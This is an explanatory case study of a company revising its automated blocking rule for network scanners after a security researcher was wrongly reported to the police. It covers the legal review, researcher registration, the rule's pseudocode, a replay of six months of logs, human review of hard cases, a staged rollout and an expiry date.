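On 5 January a researcher complains to the company. She had scanned its public servers and found one that accepted a default password, but by the time she tried to warn the company, its software had blocked her and reported her to the police. The head of security, who is the policy owner, opens a revision. He turns off automatic police reports the same day, because stopping them does not expose the network and each further report might accuse an innocent person.

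In Zeltser's terms, the old rule gave the software the most freedom where mistakes were hardest to correct. An engineer can unblock an address in seconds but can't unsend a report to the police.

**Legal and ethical review.** The company's lawyer advises that if the company wants researchers to look for flaws, it should state clearly what they may do, because hacking laws generally depend on whether access was authorised. The company can authorise testing only of its own systems, so she removes the policy's permission to test a payment page that another firm runs.

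The owner also consults three researchers and three customers. The researchers don't want to have to give their real names, and the customers don't want strangers to read their orders. He therefore lets researchers register under a pseudonym with a working contact address, and requires them to stop and tell the company if they come across customer data.

**Drafting.** A thief can register as easily as a researcher. The new rule therefore tests conduct, and registration allows only what the company could safely let a stranger do:

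```
# version 2, owner: head of security, expires 1 September
for each source that scans more than 100 ports in 10 minutes:
    if it guesses passwords, copies data or disrupts a service:
        block for 30 days and call an analyst
    else if it scans private systems or exceeds the speed limit:
        block for 7 days
    else if it is registered as a researcher:
        allow and log
    else:
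        block for 24 hours
```

The company's contact page stays open to blocked addresses, so an unregistered researcher can still report a flaw.

An engineer replays six months of logs through the new rule. The old rule had blocked and reported 2,000 sources in those logs. Nobody could register at the time, so she treats 60 sources as registered because they had published who they were or later written to the company about a flaw.

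| Conduct in the old logs | Sources | Result under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned public systems within the speed limit, and treated as registered | 60 | Allowed and logged |
| Scanned public systems within the speed limit, with no identification | 1,500 | Blocked for 24 hours |
| Scanned private systems or exceeded the speed limit | 400 | Blocked for 7 days |
| Guessed passwords, copied data or disrupted a service | 40 | Blocked for 30 days, and an analyst investigates |

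The replay exposes a mistake in the first draft, which looked for password guessing only after a scan had finished and so would have allowed a 61st source that guessed passwords while scanning. The engineer corrects the code. An analyst who did not write it checks the new results and reads 50 random cases from the 1,500 to see whether the rule is missing anything worse.

The old rule blocked the 60 allowed sources, so the logs don't record what they would have done next. Only a limited release can test what they will do and how many attackers will register once the company invites researchers to do so.

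**Cases left to people.** At the rate in the logs, an analyst will have to investigate 40 sources in six months, or about three every two weeks, which leaves time for each one. Some will be hard to judge, such as a researcher who opened one customer's order to prove that a flaw was real. Another person may describe a flaw vaguely and ask for money, which could be a clumsy request for a reward or the start of extortion. The analyst can end a block alone, but the lawyer and the policy owner must both agree to a police report. They should write to the person first, unless that would endanger customers.

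**Release and monitoring.** For two weeks from 1 February, the new rule runs beside the old one and only records what it would have done. It takes effect on 15 February on one public server that holds no customer data, and on 1 March on all the company's public systems. Each week the owner reviews the number of allowed scans, the flaws researchers report, the complaints and any attack from an address the rule had allowed. If a registered source copies customer data, the engineer on call can suspend the permission to scan for everyone. Automatic police reports stay off in any case.

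**Expiry.** The rule ends on 1 September unless the owner renews it. If it lapses, the system goes back to blocking every scanner for 24 hours, again without a police report. The company must warn registered researchers a month before then, and must not penalise anyone for a scan made while the rule allowed it. To renew the rule, the owner has to record what the permission achieved. If researchers have reported several real flaws and no allowed scan has led to an attack, he has a good case for another year. If only two people have registered, he has learned very little about the risk, and might renew the rule for three months while he finds out why so few registered.
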